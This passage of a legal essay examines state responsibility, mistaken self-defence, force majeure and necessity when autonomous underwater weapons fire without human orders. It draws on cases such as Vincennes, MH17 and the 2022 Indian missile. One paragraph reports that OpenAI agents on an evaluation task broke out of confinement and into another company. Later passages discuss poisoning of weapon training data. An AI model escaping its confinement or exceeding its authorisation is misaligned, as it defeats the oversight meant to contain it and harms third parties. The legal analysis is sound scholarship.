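The choice of theory does not change who is responsible for a weapon that works within limits its builders set, but it might for the independent machine. Gaeta points out that Article 7 does not extend to actors whose conduct is attributable only under Article 8. The state is responsible for their unauthorised acts if these are incidental to the mission, but not if they clearly go beyond it. Boutin's Article 8 argument is therefore weakest when the machine does something nobody asked for, which is the case she most needs it to cover. If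 the machine is a tool, or an agent that the law treats like an organ, the state remains responsible for such acts.

Haataja tries to close this gap by arguing that software cannot act outside its programming, so whatever it does is incidental to its mission. For software that learns, this is true only in the sense that everything it does follows from its code. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were still pursuing a narrow evaluation task, according to Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, but OpenAI had tried to confine them, and a break-in at another company is hard to call incidental to a test.

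Haataja's chapter is more convincing on another way a state might try to avoid responsibility, by giving its software legal personality under domestic law and then disclaiming what the software does. Attribution depends on an entity's actual relationship to the state, so a program completely dependent on a government would count as one of its organs whatever its status under domestic law.

The theories also differ on which moment matters. For Boutin and Pacholska, the relevant conduct is the decision to deploy, which people have time to consider. For Gaeta, it is the attack, which may come weeks later. A judge deciding whether a state made a reasonable mistake needs to know which of the two to examine.

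### Governments that hire private cyber operators

In August 2026 a US presidential memorandum ordered a program in which authorised companies conduct cyber surveillance and "cyber effects operations" against foreign criminal groups, under federal control and oversight. According to Just Security, the memorandum does not exclude the use of AI agents. It prohibits operations likely to kill or seriously injure people or to reach the threshold of a use of force. But it treats a group as a permitted target unless the intelligence agencies can clearly show a connection to a foreign government. A company could therefore attack part of a foreign state that it had mistaken for a criminal gang.

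Whether that attack would be an act of the United States depends on which rule of attribution is used. Article 5 is better for the victim because Article 7 then applies too. Cyber operations against foreign targets on a government's behalf appear to exercise governmental authority, and the Tallinn Manual's examples under this rule include a company with legal authority to conduct an offensive operation against another state. But the state's law must specifically empower the company, and the United States could argue that a memorandum and a contract don't meet that requirement.

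Article 8 applies without such a law. If a federal agency picks the target and approves the plan, the company is acting on instructions, and close supervision might also amount to effective control of the operation. The tests differ if the company's AI agent finishes with the gang's server and moves on to a foreign ministry's. Under Articles 5 and 7, the state is responsible for the second intrusion as long as the company was acting in its official role, but under Article 8 it is responsible only if that intrusion was incidental to the assigned operation. The victim would presumably argue both, and could cite as evidence the federal control that the memorandum requires. If both arguments failed, it could still argue that the United States had neglected its duty to supervise companies on its territory.

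### A weapon that another state has tampered with

The literature that describes the two fleets also describes a case of sabotage. A state builds a fleet of autonomous underwater vehicles to defend itself. Another state poisons their training data so that they will mistake harmless objects for threats. The saboteur knows that the vehicles may fire at such objects but does not necessarily want them to. The vehicles mistake a cruise ship with 1,000 passengers, registered in a neighbouring state, for one of that state's warships about to attack. They launch missiles at the ship and at a naval operations centre on the neighbour's territory.

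If the poisoning happened before the deploying state tested and approved the fleet, the missile launches are that state's act under Article 4, because its own officers examined the system, accepted it and put it to sea. Whether the state can plead force majeure because of the sabotage is a question about excuses, which comes later.

In another version, the saboteur hacks the vehicles after testing. If its hackers then steer them and fire the missiles by remote control, the saboteur's own organs have carried out the attack with the deploying state's weapons. The deploying state did not fire those weapons, though it may have guarded them badly.

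The difficult case is in between, where the hackers alter the software once and leave the fleet to run. Boutin's approach attributes the fleet's acts to the deploying state, because its officers still chose to keep armed vehicles at sea. Gaeta's approach does the same, as long as that state still counts as the user. Pacholska's does so under Article 7, by treating the vehicles as agents that exceeded their authority. None of the three approaches determines how much tampering is needed before one navy's weapon counts as another's.

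In a footnote to its commentary on Article 7, the Commission considered a human counterpart, in which one state bribes another state's official to perform an official act. It thought the bribing state would be responsible under Article 8, or under Article 17 on directing and controlling another state's wrongful act. Article 7 would govern what the bribed official's state owed to third parties. By analogy, the neighbour could claim against the deploying state for the missiles and separately against the saboteur.

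Article 18, on coercion, looks like a more direct basis for the claim against the saboteur, but it fits the facts poorly. It makes a state responsible for an act that it coerces another state to commit, if the act would, but for the coercion, be a wrongful act of the coerced state and the coercing state knows the circumstances. Coercion in the Commission's sense leaves the victim no effective choice except to comply. The deploying state lacked information because the saboteur had deceived it, but it had choices throughout and could have tested for longer or kept its fleet in port. The knowledge requirement is also a problem, because the saboteur knew that harmless objects were at risk but may have known nothing about this ship.

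The saboteur is still responsible for what its own people did. If its intelligence service corrupted the data, that is the act of a state organ under Article 4. It wrongs the deploying state by interfering with its armed forces, and it may also wrong the neighbour. According to Haataja, lawyers generally regard Stuxnet as a use of force because it physically damaged centrifuges. The poisoned data also led to physical damage, but through another state's missiles and at a place and time the saboteur did not choose, whereas Stuxnet's makers chose the machines it broke. A court would have to decide whether the ban on force covers harm caused this indirectly. Before that, the neighbour would have to find out who had poisoned the data.

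### The fleets of A and B

In the encounter between A and B, each fleet belonged to a navy, which is a state organ, and nobody had lent, hired, bribed or hacked anything. The sonar and the warning shots are therefore A's acts, and the jamming and the missiles are B's. This would be true even if contractors had written the software, because naval officers put the vehicles to sea.

Boutin's approach would class both fleets as weapons that act alone once activated, and would attribute their fire to each state through the people who approved the response rules. Gaeta's account fits slightly less well, because it describes people who launch an attack, and B's officers only sent out a patrol. But it requires only that a state organ deployed the weapon, which B cannot deny.

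Some rules do depend on a human being. The law of the sea obliges states to require the master of a ship to help people in distress, and Gaeta notes a debate about whether that duty applies to a ship with no master aboard. But Article 2(4) of the UN Charter binds the state itself, so the absence of a crew does not exempt B.

If B is responsible for the missiles that its vehicles launched by themselves, A is responsible in the same way for the warning shots. Attribution does not determine which of the two broke the law, since an act attributed to a state may be either a breach or lawful self-defence.

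## Whether a machine's mistake breaks the law, and which excuses hold

B will claim that it sank A's fleet in self-defence. A will reply that a few warning shots were not an attack, and that B's vehicles used force in error. Whether such an error breaks the law depends on what standard of care the rules on force require, and neither the UN Charter nor the ILC Articles sets one. Few lawyers have written about this question, and hardly any have considered it for machines.

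### Two readings of the Charter

On the strict reading, a state breaks Article 2(4) if it uses force when there was no real armed attack to defend against, however careful it was. The text favours this reading, because Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and an imagined attack has not occurred. Article 21 of the ILC Articles doesn't help the mistaken state, because it covers only a "lawful measure of self-defence" that conforms with the Charter, so a judge would still have to apply Article 51.

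On the lenient reading, a state does not breach the Charter if its mistake of fact was honest and objectively reasonable. A mistake is objectively reasonable if a careful state with the same information would have made it too, so a negligent or reckless state would still be responsible. The best argument for this reading is that a defender has to act before it knows all the facts. Some states also accept self-defence against an attack that is imminent but has not begun. Nobody can be certain that such an attack will happen, so anyone who accepts that right already judges defenders by what they could reasonably believe.

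The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert text that does not bind states, takes the lenient view for cyber operations. It requires a "reasonable determination" that an armed attack has occurred or is about to, and says this determination should be judged only on the information the state had at the time.

The legal scholar Marko Milanovic tentatively reached a narrower conclusion, that the law might allow for an honest and reasonable mistake in an on-the-spot defensive reaction, when the need to act is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment of deliberation". Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote those words in the dispute over Britain's 1837 raid on the *Caroline*, a steamer that supplied Canadian rebels. The exception would protect a sailor with seconds to react, but not a government that spends months misreading its intelligence and then invades a neighbour.

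An older incident may support the strict reading. In 1904 Russian warships on their way to fight Japan fired on British trawlers at the Dogger Bank in the North Sea, mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. An international commission of inquiry found the firing unjustifiable. RMLNLU Law Review's *The Downing of Flight PS752* (2021) treats this as absolute liability because the commission found no military negligence by the Russian commander. One inquiry is weak support for that conclusion. International law had no general ban on force in 1904, and the commissioners may have thought that the gunners had no good reason to think there were torpedo boats among the trawlers.

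Lawyers also disagree about what kind of defence a mistake would be, and the classification affects who pays for the damage. Vidmar separates justifications, which make an act lawful, from excuses, which apply to a deliberate wrong that was the lesser evil. He criticises the ILC Articles for conflating the two. Self-defence is a justification under this scheme, but mistaken self-defence fits neither category well, because the Charter authorises a response to a real attack and the mistaken state did not knowingly choose a lesser evil.

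### The shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655

The main modern evidence of what states think about mistaken attacks comes from a human error. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which had been fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, fired two missiles at an Iran Air Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Euronews (2020), the crew thought the aircraft was an Iranian fighter coming to attack them. The US government first announced that the ship had defended itself against hostile aircraft, and about twelve hours later the Pentagon admitted the mistake. US Navy investigators found that crew members had reported the aircraft descending, although the ship's system had recorded it climbing.

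The American government suggested that a state may escape responsibility for using force if it wrongly believes it is under armed attack. Britain, France, Italy, West Germany, Japan, Argentina and Brazil seemed to agree, at least for this incident. Iran disagreed. It argued in its written case to the International Court of Justice that the ship had destroyed an aircraft in Iranian airspace and violated the most fundamental principles of international law. The court never ruled on this. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims. It expressed regret but did not accept legal responsibility.

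Eight governments did not regard a mistaken use of force as automatically unlawful, which counts against the strict reading. But eight states are too few to establish a custom, and five of the seven that supported the United States were its close allies. The payment proves little either way. Some scholars infer from such voluntary payments that states do not regard honest mistakes as violations, but Pacholska calls this argument feeble, because states also compensate victims of obvious violations without admitting responsibility. No one settled whether the crew's mistake was reasonable, though the investigators' finding about the climbing aircraft suggests that a more careful crew would have avoided it.

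For airliners, the law has since become more specific. Under Article 3 *bis* of the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, states must refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. States adopted the article in 1984, and it entered into force in 1998. According to the European Court of Human Rights in *Ioppa and Others v. Ukraine* (2026), the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization found in June 2025 that Russia had breached the article when a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, and Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice that September. The people who fired the missile probably mistook the plane for a military aircraft, but the Council still found a breach. This gives some support to the strict reading, but only for airliners, and the mistake over MH17 was not reasonable anyway.

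### What a careful state would do before deployment

The legal scholar who devised the two-fleet example tentatively accepts the lenient reading. She holds that a state must act in good faith and in an objectively reasonable way, whether a person or a machine starts the shooting. When it is a machine, the state has to take most of that care before sending it to sea.

A reasonable state would train the system on enough data of good quality. It would test it both during development and under operating conditions, remembering that other states are probably building autonomous systems that theirs may meet. It would make sure that the system uses force only when necessary and in proportion to the attack, and would carry out a thorough legal review of the weapon. To these steps she adds some stricter checks:

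- The state should demand very high confidence in the system's performance before approving it.
- It should have friendly hackers try to break in.
- It should pit the system against an adversarial one, either its own or an ally's.

She is not sure that states would consider these extra checks part of ordinary reasonableness. If they would not, she proposes a higher standard, "abundance of caution", modelled on the precautionary rules that states sometimes make for hazards that science does not yet fully understand. The checks are the same under both proposals, but their legal force differs. B's fleet has already sailed, so A can hold B to the checks only if reasonableness already requires them. A new standard would not bind any state until states accepted it.

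### A malfunction that sinks two warships

Her first scenario involves only one autonomous fleet. A state keeps underwater vehicles at sea indefinitely, armed with missiles to launch at the source of any attack or imminent threat. The fleet has passed the navy's standard tests, including some under realistic operating conditions. Two foreign warships then cross the state's territorial sea in innocent passage, the right of foreign ships to pass through if they do nothing threatening. The vehicles malfunction, misidentify the passage as an imminent attack, and sink both ships.

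This is plainly a breach on the strict reading, but on the lenient reading it depends on why the fleet failed. The engineers may have used poor data or made the system too sensitive, the testers may have misread their results, or the commanders may have sent the fleet into waters it was not suited to. The builders may never find the cause. She would put the burden of proof on the deploying state, which has the records, so a state that cannot explain the failure would have trouble showing that it acted reasonably. She also expects a reasonable state to switch off the remaining vehicles and retest them.

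She thinks the state would probably lose under the stricter checks, because robust testing, hostile trials and a high confidence threshold should have prevented the error. This is a weak point in the proposal, since no amount of testing removes every fault. A judge who treats the accident as proof of poor testing has in effect returned to the strict reading. To avoid this, the judge would have to examine the tests the state ran and decide whether they were adequate given what engineers knew then, even though two warships had sunk.

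### Applying the standard to the two fleets

It is not clear that A used force at all. Under the US Navy's 2022 handbook for commanders, warning shots are not a use of force, and if other states agree, A's vehicles did not breach Article 2(4) by firing them. If other states disagree, A has to defend its response rule as reasonable. That is difficult, because jamming is not very threatening and A's vehicles gave no other warning first. American maritime police, by comparison, may fire warning shots only after other signals have failed. A navy has even less reason to rely on warning shots if it knows that other states' unmanned craft are in the area and may not understand them.

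B certainly used force. On the strict reading, it is responsible unless A's warning shots were an armed attack, which is hard to argue because they were meant to miss and did. On the lenient reading, B could say that shots fired underwater in international waters look like an attack, and that a soldier under fire may shoot back. But a soldier's life is at risk, and nobody was aboard B's vehicles. B's fleet also sank all of A's vehicles, which is a lot of force to use in response to shots that hit nothing. The paper that presents this example finds B's conduct hard to judge in isolation. It concludes more firmly that both states acted unreasonably, because they should have foreseen such an encounter.

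This conclusion makes the defence of mistake harder to sustain. A's sonar correctly detected jamming, and B's sensors correctly detected incoming shots, but the vehicles then followed rules that treated jamming as hostile and every shot as an attack. B's classification of a warning shot as an armed attack looks more like a mistake of law than a mistake of fact, and even the lenient reading does not excuse a mistake of law. The only people who were wrong about the facts were those who assumed that their fleet would not meet another unmanned one, and the published warnings make that assumption hard to defend.

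The strict reading is therefore better for A, because under it B is responsible for the sinking and A may have done nothing unlawful. If reasonableness is the test, A's own carelessness also counts against A.

### Mistakes about targets during a war

IHL gives judges more guidance. They ask whether a reasonable commander with the same information would have made the same decision, and try to ignore information that emerged later. A commander who took all feasible precautions may therefore misidentify a target without breaking the law. A few scholars have proposed strict liability for serious violations, but states have not adopted it.

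Lawyers still disagree about whether this tolerance extends to the rule of distinction. The rule does not expressly mention intent, so some argue that any attack on civilians breaks it, even by mistake. Pacholska finds modest support for the opposite view. In 2005 the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission declined to hold Eritrea responsible for shelling that destroyed civilian property, because the evidence did not suggest that Eritrea meant to target civilians or otherwise acted unlawfully. In 2017 the English High Court described the rule as a ban on intentional attacks against civilians, and Israel, New Zealand and the United States have taken similar positions.

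In the most important recent judgment, *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights saw no need to decide whether an honest and reasonable mistake of fact excuses a breach of distinction. The court accepted that whoever fired the missile at MH17 probably took the airliner for a military aircraft, but it found no sign that the mistake was honest and reasonable. Milanovic and Shah had addressed mistake of fact in their submission to the court, *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia, Merits Amicus Curiae Brief*. Khachatryan (2025), in *The Judgment in Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, reports that the judges acknowledged how common mistakes are in war and treated feasible precautions as the decisive question.

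The court's reasoning about the weapon matters more for autonomous systems than its reasoning about the crew. The launcher's radar could identify only Russia's own military aircraft and marked everything else, including airliners, as an enemy. The court held that using such a launcher without other means of identifying military targets violates the principle of distinction. B's vehicles have a similar defect because they have no category for warning shots. Russia also did not tell the court how the crew had chosen the target, so the judges inferred that nobody had verified it. A navy that keeps its test records secret after an accident risks the same inference. However, the court applied human rights law and IHL, and neither government had asked it to rule on the Charter.

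In a hypothetical case from Pacholska, whether the law is broken also depends on precautions. An automated gun guards a military base near the front. Villagers fleeing an attack approach in the dark, carrying machetes for protection, and do not heed the warnings. The system marks them as a threat. In one version, the commander asks human sentries to check, they wrongly confirm that the group is hostile, and the commander orders the gun to fire. Pacholska sees no breach here, provided no other precaution was feasible. In the other version, the gun fires without a second check, which she does see as a breach because more could have been done to verify the target. This conclusion depends on sentries being available. Underwater, there may be nobody to ask, and the commander's precautions then consist mainly of deciding where to send the system and what it may shoot at.

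Neither A nor B broke IHL, because the warning shots hit nothing and both fleets were military targets. If one of B's missiles had struck a passing ferry, the quality of B's precautions would have mattered greatly. Just Security's *Iran Plane Downing* (2020), on the Ukrainian airliner Iran shot down that January, concluded that a mistaken attack of this kind probably violates IHL without being a war crime.

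### Whose belief counts when a machine fires

The lenient reading assumes that a person held some belief about the facts. The officers of the *Vincennes* had a belief about one aircraft, and a court could have asked whether that belief was honest and reasonable. When B's missiles launched, nobody at B's headquarters had any belief about A's vehicles.

A court might treat the machine's classification as the state's belief, but software is neither honest nor dishonest, and no one has worked out how a "reasonable machine" would classify a contact. The court could instead examine the people who approved the system. Marques, whose article on cyber operations favours looking at effects over intentions, would ask what harm was reasonably foreseeable when the state deployed the system.

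Those people's beliefs are of a different kind, however. Suppose a navy's tests show that its vehicles wrongly perceive an attack, and fire, once in 10,000 encounters. If the fleet has 50 vehicles and each meets 20 objects a day, there are 1,000 encounters a day and a wrongful launch about every ten days. At one error in ten million encounters, the navy could expect a wrongful launch about every 27 years. In both cases the officers who approve the fleet make no mistake of fact, because they know the error rate and accept it. They do not know which ship the fleet will hit, but they are deciding how much risk to impose on other people.

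*'Mistakes' in War* (Hathaway, 2024), a lecture based on the US military's own assessments of civilian casualties, argues that some errors by human forces are also the predictable and avoidable result of a system that does too little to learn. For software, a test report can give the expected error rate.

The timing also creates a problem for Milanovic's exception, which he reserved for reactions that leave no time for deliberation. If the relevant act is the attack, as Gaeta's theory of attribution implies, there was no time to deliberate, but nobody held a mistaken belief. If the relevant act is the decision to deploy, as Boutin and Pacholska argue, people did hold beliefs, but they had months to consider them. An autonomous weapon falls outside the exception in both cases, so a state that wants to plead a reasonable mistake needs a broader version of the defence, which has less legal authority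 behind it.

The deploying state could fairly reply that if its vehicles make fewer errors than frightened sailors would, it seems perverse to excuse the sailors and not the vehicles. A court could accept this by asking whether the error rate was reasonable compared with the alternatives, including sending a crew or sending nothing. The state would then have to produce its error figures. For the two fleets, these would have to cover encounters with other machines, which neither A nor B tested.

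### Force majeure

A state that has breached its obligation may plead force majeure under Article 23 of the ILC Articles. It must prove every element of the definition, and the plea still fails if the situation is due to the state's own conduct, alone or with other causes, or if the state assumed the risk.

Albader (2023), in *Exploring the Applicability of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict*, gives two examples that show how narrow the force majeure plea is. Bombs that fall by accident from a military aircraft in distress may qualify if the crew could not have avoided the emergency. But when French officers at target practice in 1906 killed an American aboard a passing ship, France had to pay because the accident resulted from neglect. Albader applies the elements of the plea to violations of international humanitarian law by autonomous weapons and concludes that it should never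 succeed in such cases.

**An irresistible force or unforeseen event.** A state needs only one of these. Arbitrators excused Greece from returning a French-run lighthouse it had requisitioned in 1915, because unforeseen enemy action had destroyed it. Albader thinks that malfunctions of autonomous weapons no longer count as unforeseen. In 2007 a semi-autonomous gun malfunctioned and killed several South African soldiers, and in 2015 the International Committee of the Red Cross warned that the more autonomous a weapon is, the less predictably it will comply with the law. The paper with the two-fleet example takes the same view of clashes between machines. An encounter like that of A and B might have been force majeure in 2015, when such vehicles were rare, but the paper calls it "eminently foreseeable" now.

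**Beyond the state's control.** Article 23 is about control over the event, and a state may lose control of a weapon it deployed deliberately. Albader argues that a state can never claim a weapon's malfunction was beyond its control, because it chose to deploy the weapon. This goes too far, since the air force whose bombs fell by accident had also chosen to fly the aircraft.

**Material impossibility** excuses a state only if it could not comply. Greater difficulty or expense is not enough. Albader accepts that a state could meet this test if hackers seized its weapons and it could not regain control, or if a weapon malfunctioned beyond repair. B cannot meet it, because its vehicles worked and only the rule B had given them kept them from holding their fire.

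A plea of force majeure can fail because of the state's own conduct. Burundi made this plea after it broke off relations with Libya and expelled Libyan nationals, and arbitrators rejected it because Burundi's own decision had created the impossibility. A state that merely contributed to the situation in good faith may still succeed, so a navy with a small flaw in its testing would not automatically lose. B has a weaker case because its own response rule produced the launch.

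Albader thinks every plea about autonomous weapons must fail on **assumed risk**, even if it has passed the earlier steps. A state can assume a risk expressly, by agreement or by clear implication. She argues that a state that takes every precaution against malfunction or hacking shows that it knew of the danger, and that it accepts the danger by deploying the weapon anyway.

This last argument has a problem, because it also applies to ordinary weapons. Every navy knows that guns and missiles sometimes fail, yet Pacholska notes that lawyers usually regard a simple mechanical malfunction as force majeure, although an overlooked design fault may make the state responsible. Albader cites the treaty under which states that launch space objects are absolutely liable for damage on the ground, but states accepted that risk by agreement and have made no such agreement about autonomous weapons. Part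 of her case is a proposal that states create a framework making clear that they assume all these risks. Until they do, a state whose well-tested weapon suffers a freak hardware fault can probably still plead force majeure. A and B cannot make that plea, because their vehicles suffered no fault.

Article 26 also rules out every excuse on the list when a state breaches a peremptory norm, a rule so fundamental that states cannot contract out of it. The ban on aggression is such a norm. Lawyers disagree about whether that ban covers every unlawful use of force. If it does, force majeure could never excuse an unlawful use of force, and a state whose machine fired in error could rely only on a reading of the Charter that allows for mistakes.

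The plea is most likely to succeed in cases of sabotage. In the case of the poisoned fleet and the cruise ship, if the poisoning came before the navy's tests and competent tests would have revealed it, the navy was careless and cannot blame the saboteur. If hackers got past reasonable security and altered the software after testing, the event looks more like an external force. Albader would still refuse the plea, since hacking is a known danger. Marques argues that a state should normally anticipate data poisoning because it is well documented, and that only highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation might break the causal chain between deployment and harm. Marques's rule seems better because it gives navies a reason to spend money on security.

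### Compensation when an excuse succeeds

Under Article 27(b) of the ILC Articles, a state with a valid excuse may still have to address compensation for "any material loss caused by the act in question". The International Law Commission reasoned that a state protecting its own interests should not be able to shift the cost onto an innocent one. The provision creates no fixed duty to pay, and the Commission left the states concerned to agree on whether compensation is due and how much. "Material loss" is also narrower than the injury a wrongdoer must repair, which includes moral damage.

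The analysis of the two-warship scenario suggests that the deploying state may owe money under Article 27(b) even if its error was reasonable, though it acknowledges that this is debatable. But Article 27(b) applies to the excuses on the Commission's list, which does not include mistake of fact. On the lenient reading, a reasonable mistake means that there was no breach, so there is nothing to excuse and Article 27(b) does not apply. If the mistake counted as an excuse, the breach would remain in principle, and the state that lost its warships could at least ask for their value.

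The state that lost the warships did nothing wrong under any theory. On the strict reading, it would receive full reparation. If mistake were an excuse, it would have an arguable claim. On the lenient reading, it would have no claim under the ILC Articles, regardless of the value of the ships or the number of sailors who drowned.

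## What the other side may lawfully do in reply

A state that loses ships to another state's machines must decide how to respond long before any court rules on who was at fault. It may use force only against an armed attack, and only as far as its defence requires. If either condition is not met, it can still protest, claim reparation and take countermeasures.

### Whether an attack nobody ordered is an armed attack

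The International Court of Justice has never ruled on an attack that no human decided to make, and its two main judgments on armed attacks don't settle whether an armed attack must be intentional. In the *Nicaragua* case of 1986, it distinguished armed attacks from frontier incidents by their "scale and effects". Marques takes this to mean that the attacker's intentions don't matter. But later in the same judgment, the court said it knew too little about "the circumstances of these incursions or their possible motivations" to decide easily whether some raids from Nicaragua into Honduras and Costa Rica were an armed attack. By citing possible motivations, the court implied that they are relevant.

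The International Court of Justice (2003) went further in the *Oil Platforms* case. In October 1987, during the war between Iran and Iraq, a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, and injured six of its crew. The United States blamed Iran and attacked Iranian oil platforms three days later. The court found that the United States had not proved who fired the missile. It then assumed for the sake of argument that Iran was behind this and several other incidents, and still found no armed attack. The court reasoned that a missile fired from more than 100 kilometres away could not have been aimed at that particular tanker. It also found that no one had shown that a mine that damaged another ship was laid "with the specific intention of harming that ship" or other American vessels.

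Green argues in *Self-Defence* that the court was wrong to consider the attacker's intention, and that only the gravity of the attack should count. No treaty on self-defence mentions intention, states do not refer to it when they judge each other's claims, and outsiders can only guess what a state intended. The court's approach also produces an odd result when a state mines a shipping lane without warning and destroys a foreign ship. The state has breached both the Charter and IHL, but the victim might have no right of self-defence because the mines were not meant for anyone in particular.

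Green also separates an intention to harm a particular state from an intention to attack anyone. The passage in *Oil Platforms* concerns the first kind, but an accident between machines may involve neither. B's officers did not plan to attack A, but they did intend their vehicles to fire at whatever shot in their direction, and a court could treat that standing instruction as sufficient intention. A court could not find such an intention behind the fleet that malfunctioned and sank two warships in innocent passage, because nobody wanted that fleet to fire at harmless ships under any conditions. If intention is required, the state that lost those warships may have suffered no armed attack, however many sailors died. This seems too harsh on the victim, and Green's test avoids it. But the test also allows force in reply to a pure accident, so preventing a war then depends on the requirement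 of necessity.

Leys raises a different doubt, based on *Nicaragua*, where the court said that sending armed bands into another country can be an armed attack but that supplying weapons to them is not. Leys reasons that if autonomous weapons count as weapons and not as soldiers, the harm they do without a human command might not be an armed attack either. The analogy is weak, because a navy that puts its own armed vehicles to sea is not supplying anybody. Leys also relies on the court's treatment of naval mines, but in 2003 the court expressly left open whether mining a single warship could be enough. The court's main difficulty in that case was that the evidence that Iran had laid the mine was inconclusive.

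Leys's other suggestion, to treat small clashes between machines like minor border incidents, is more useful. In 2005 the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission held that local border encounters between small infantry units are not armed attacks, even if people die. Applying that rule to machines would leave the state responsible for the harm but deny its opponent a right to shoot back. A's warning shots would clearly fall below the threshold for an armed attack, but the destruction of A's whole fleet probably would not. The United States would be hard to persuade, since it has long held that any unlawful use of force triggers a right of self-defence.

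### When a reply is still necessary

Green defines necessity as requiring that force be a last resort. The defending state must have exhausted peaceful measures, or the situation must be so extreme that nobody could reasonably expect it to try them. Proportionality limits force to what is needed to stop or repel the attack, and does not require a like-for-like response. In *Oil Platforms* the United States asked for some discretion in judging what was necessary, but the International Court of Justice refused, calling the requirement "strict and objective".

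Suppose the navy whose fleet sank the two warships calls the other side within minutes to say that its vehicles malfunctioned, that it has switched off the rest, and that it will hand over their data. If this is true, there is no further attack to repel, and any force the victim used would be punishment, which lawyers call an armed reprisal. The Security Council condemned such reprisals in 1964, after British air attacks on Yemen, and the General Assembly declared in 1970 that states have a duty to refrain from them. The scholar who devised the two-fleet example reasons in the same way that, in the case of the poisoned fleet, the neighbouring state should conclude that a forcible reply is unnecessary if it believes the report of sabotage.

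The report has to do more than express regret. If the navy has lost contact with its vehicles and they are still firing, the victim may destroy them even if it believes the apology, though it would have no reason to bomb the port they came from. The victim also has to consider that an attacker could call a deliberate first strike a malfunction to gain time, so the navy has a reason to send data with its apology.

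Governments sometimes prefer to believe that an attack was a mistake. When Iran shot down an American drone in 2019, President Trump suggested that a "loose and stupid" officer had done it by mistake. Leys cites this as an example of how blaming an error lets leaders avoid a fight without looking weak at home.

None of this helps if a machine replies within seconds, because no message can arrive in time. B could argue that a court should judge necessity at the moment its vehicles fired, when nothing indicated that A's shots were only warnings. But B's engineers chose how long the vehicles would wait. A crewed ship may have only a few seconds to stop an incoming missile, and an automatic gun that shoots the missile down harms nobody on the other side. B's vehicles had no crew to protect, and they destroyed A's vehicles that had fired.

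Leys would therefore require swarms of autonomous weapons to take the first hit before firing back, unless human life is in danger. If a swarm on a disputed border calculates that an incoming missile will destroy 5 to 10% of its drones, it may take evasive action but may not fire at the missile or its launcher until the missile has exploded. That loss is reasonable for a swarm of a hundred cheap drones, but a navy with four expensive submersibles could lose all of them in the first strike and would probably refuse to follow the rule.

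Leys also argues that proportionality may oblige a machine to hold its fire if the attack threatens only the machine and the reply would endanger people. Nobody was aboard A's vehicles, so that objection does not apply to B, but the imbalance between warning shots and a sunken fleet still counts against B. In *Oil Platforms* the court found that a large American operation, which destroyed two Iranian frigates among other things, was disproportionate to the mining of one warship that was badly damaged but did not sink.

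### The Indian missile that landed in Pakistan

On the evening of 9 March 2022, an unarmed supersonic cruise missile flew from northern India into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. According to Pakistan's military, the missile travelled 124 kilometres through Pakistani airspace in just under four minutes. It damaged some property but hurt nobody.

India gave no warning, and Pakistan's military was the first to make the incident public, on 10 March. On 11 March India's defence ministry said that a technical malfunction during routine maintenance had caused an accidental firing. It called the incident deeply regrettable and announced a high-level inquiry. Pakistan asked why India had not informed it at once and demanded a joint investigation, which India did not grant. In August the Indian Air Force announced that the government had dismissed three officers who had departed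 from standard procedures.

Pakistan did not fire back. Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that Pakistan had prepared to strike India with a similar missile but held off because its first assessment suggested that something was amiss. Its officers had seen a single missile with no explosives, and no other attack had followed. They reached the right conclusion about two days before India said anything.

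The law would also have weighed against a forcible reply, since one unarmed missile that hurt nobody is hardly a grave use of force, and once it had crashed there was nothing left to repel. A missile with a warhead, still in the air, would have been a harder case. India's explanation changed between March and August, from a technical malfunction to human error. A state hurrying to reassure its neighbour may get the cause wrong, but the mistake need not affect the necessity of a forcible reply, as long as the state is right that nobody meant to attack and that no more missiles are coming.

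If Pakistan had automated its reply, four minutes would have been plenty of time to launch it. Pakistan held back because people doubted what they were seeing. The official notice arrived far too late to have helped.

### When both states claim self-defence

After a clash between machines, each government can produce sensor records in which the other side acts first. On the strict reading of the Charter, at most one of them can validly claim self-defence in a given exchange, because self-defence must respond to an unlawful attack, and lawful self-defence is not one. An American tribunal at Nuremberg stated the rule that "there can be no self-defense against self-defense". Both claims can also fail, and here they probably do.

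A can't justify its shots as self-defence, since jamming a sonar is not an armed attack. It has to argue that warning shots are not a use of force. If the court agrees, B can't claim self-defence either, because A used no force against it. Otherwise, B still has to show that shots meant to miss were grave enough to be an armed attack, or persuade the court to adopt the American view that force need not be grave to count as one.

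The sinking of the fleet gives A its strongest claim to have suffered an armed attack, but the exchange is over by then, so the claim is of little use. If A sends bombers the next morning, it is carrying out a reprisal rather than acting in self-defence, unless B's vehicles are about to attack again.

On the lenient reading, a state that honestly and reasonably believes it is under attack acts lawfully when it responds with force, even if it is mistaken. Two careful states could therefore each believe that the other had attacked, and both could lawfully go on shooting until one of them learned the truth. Domestic criminal law tolerates this outcome between two frightened people, whose fight is soon over, but between two navies it could permit a war. That is a good reason to treat a reasonable mistake as an excuse for a breach and not as proof that there was none. The mistaken state would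 then escape some of the consequences, but its opponent would still have been responding to an unlawful attack.

Each state must also prove its case. In *Oil Platforms*, the court placed the burden of proving an armed attack on the state that claims self-defence, and said that it need not decide who had fired if the evidence was insufficient. A's recordings may be on the seabed with its vehicles, so B could hold most of the surviving evidence. Leys notes a similar problem with the Harpy drone, which destroys its own data when it dives into a radar, and proposes that an autonomous weapon transmit the data behind its decision to a friendly system before it fires. Under water, where radio hardly works, a recorder that floats to the surface might be more realistic.

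### When the exchange becomes an armed conflict

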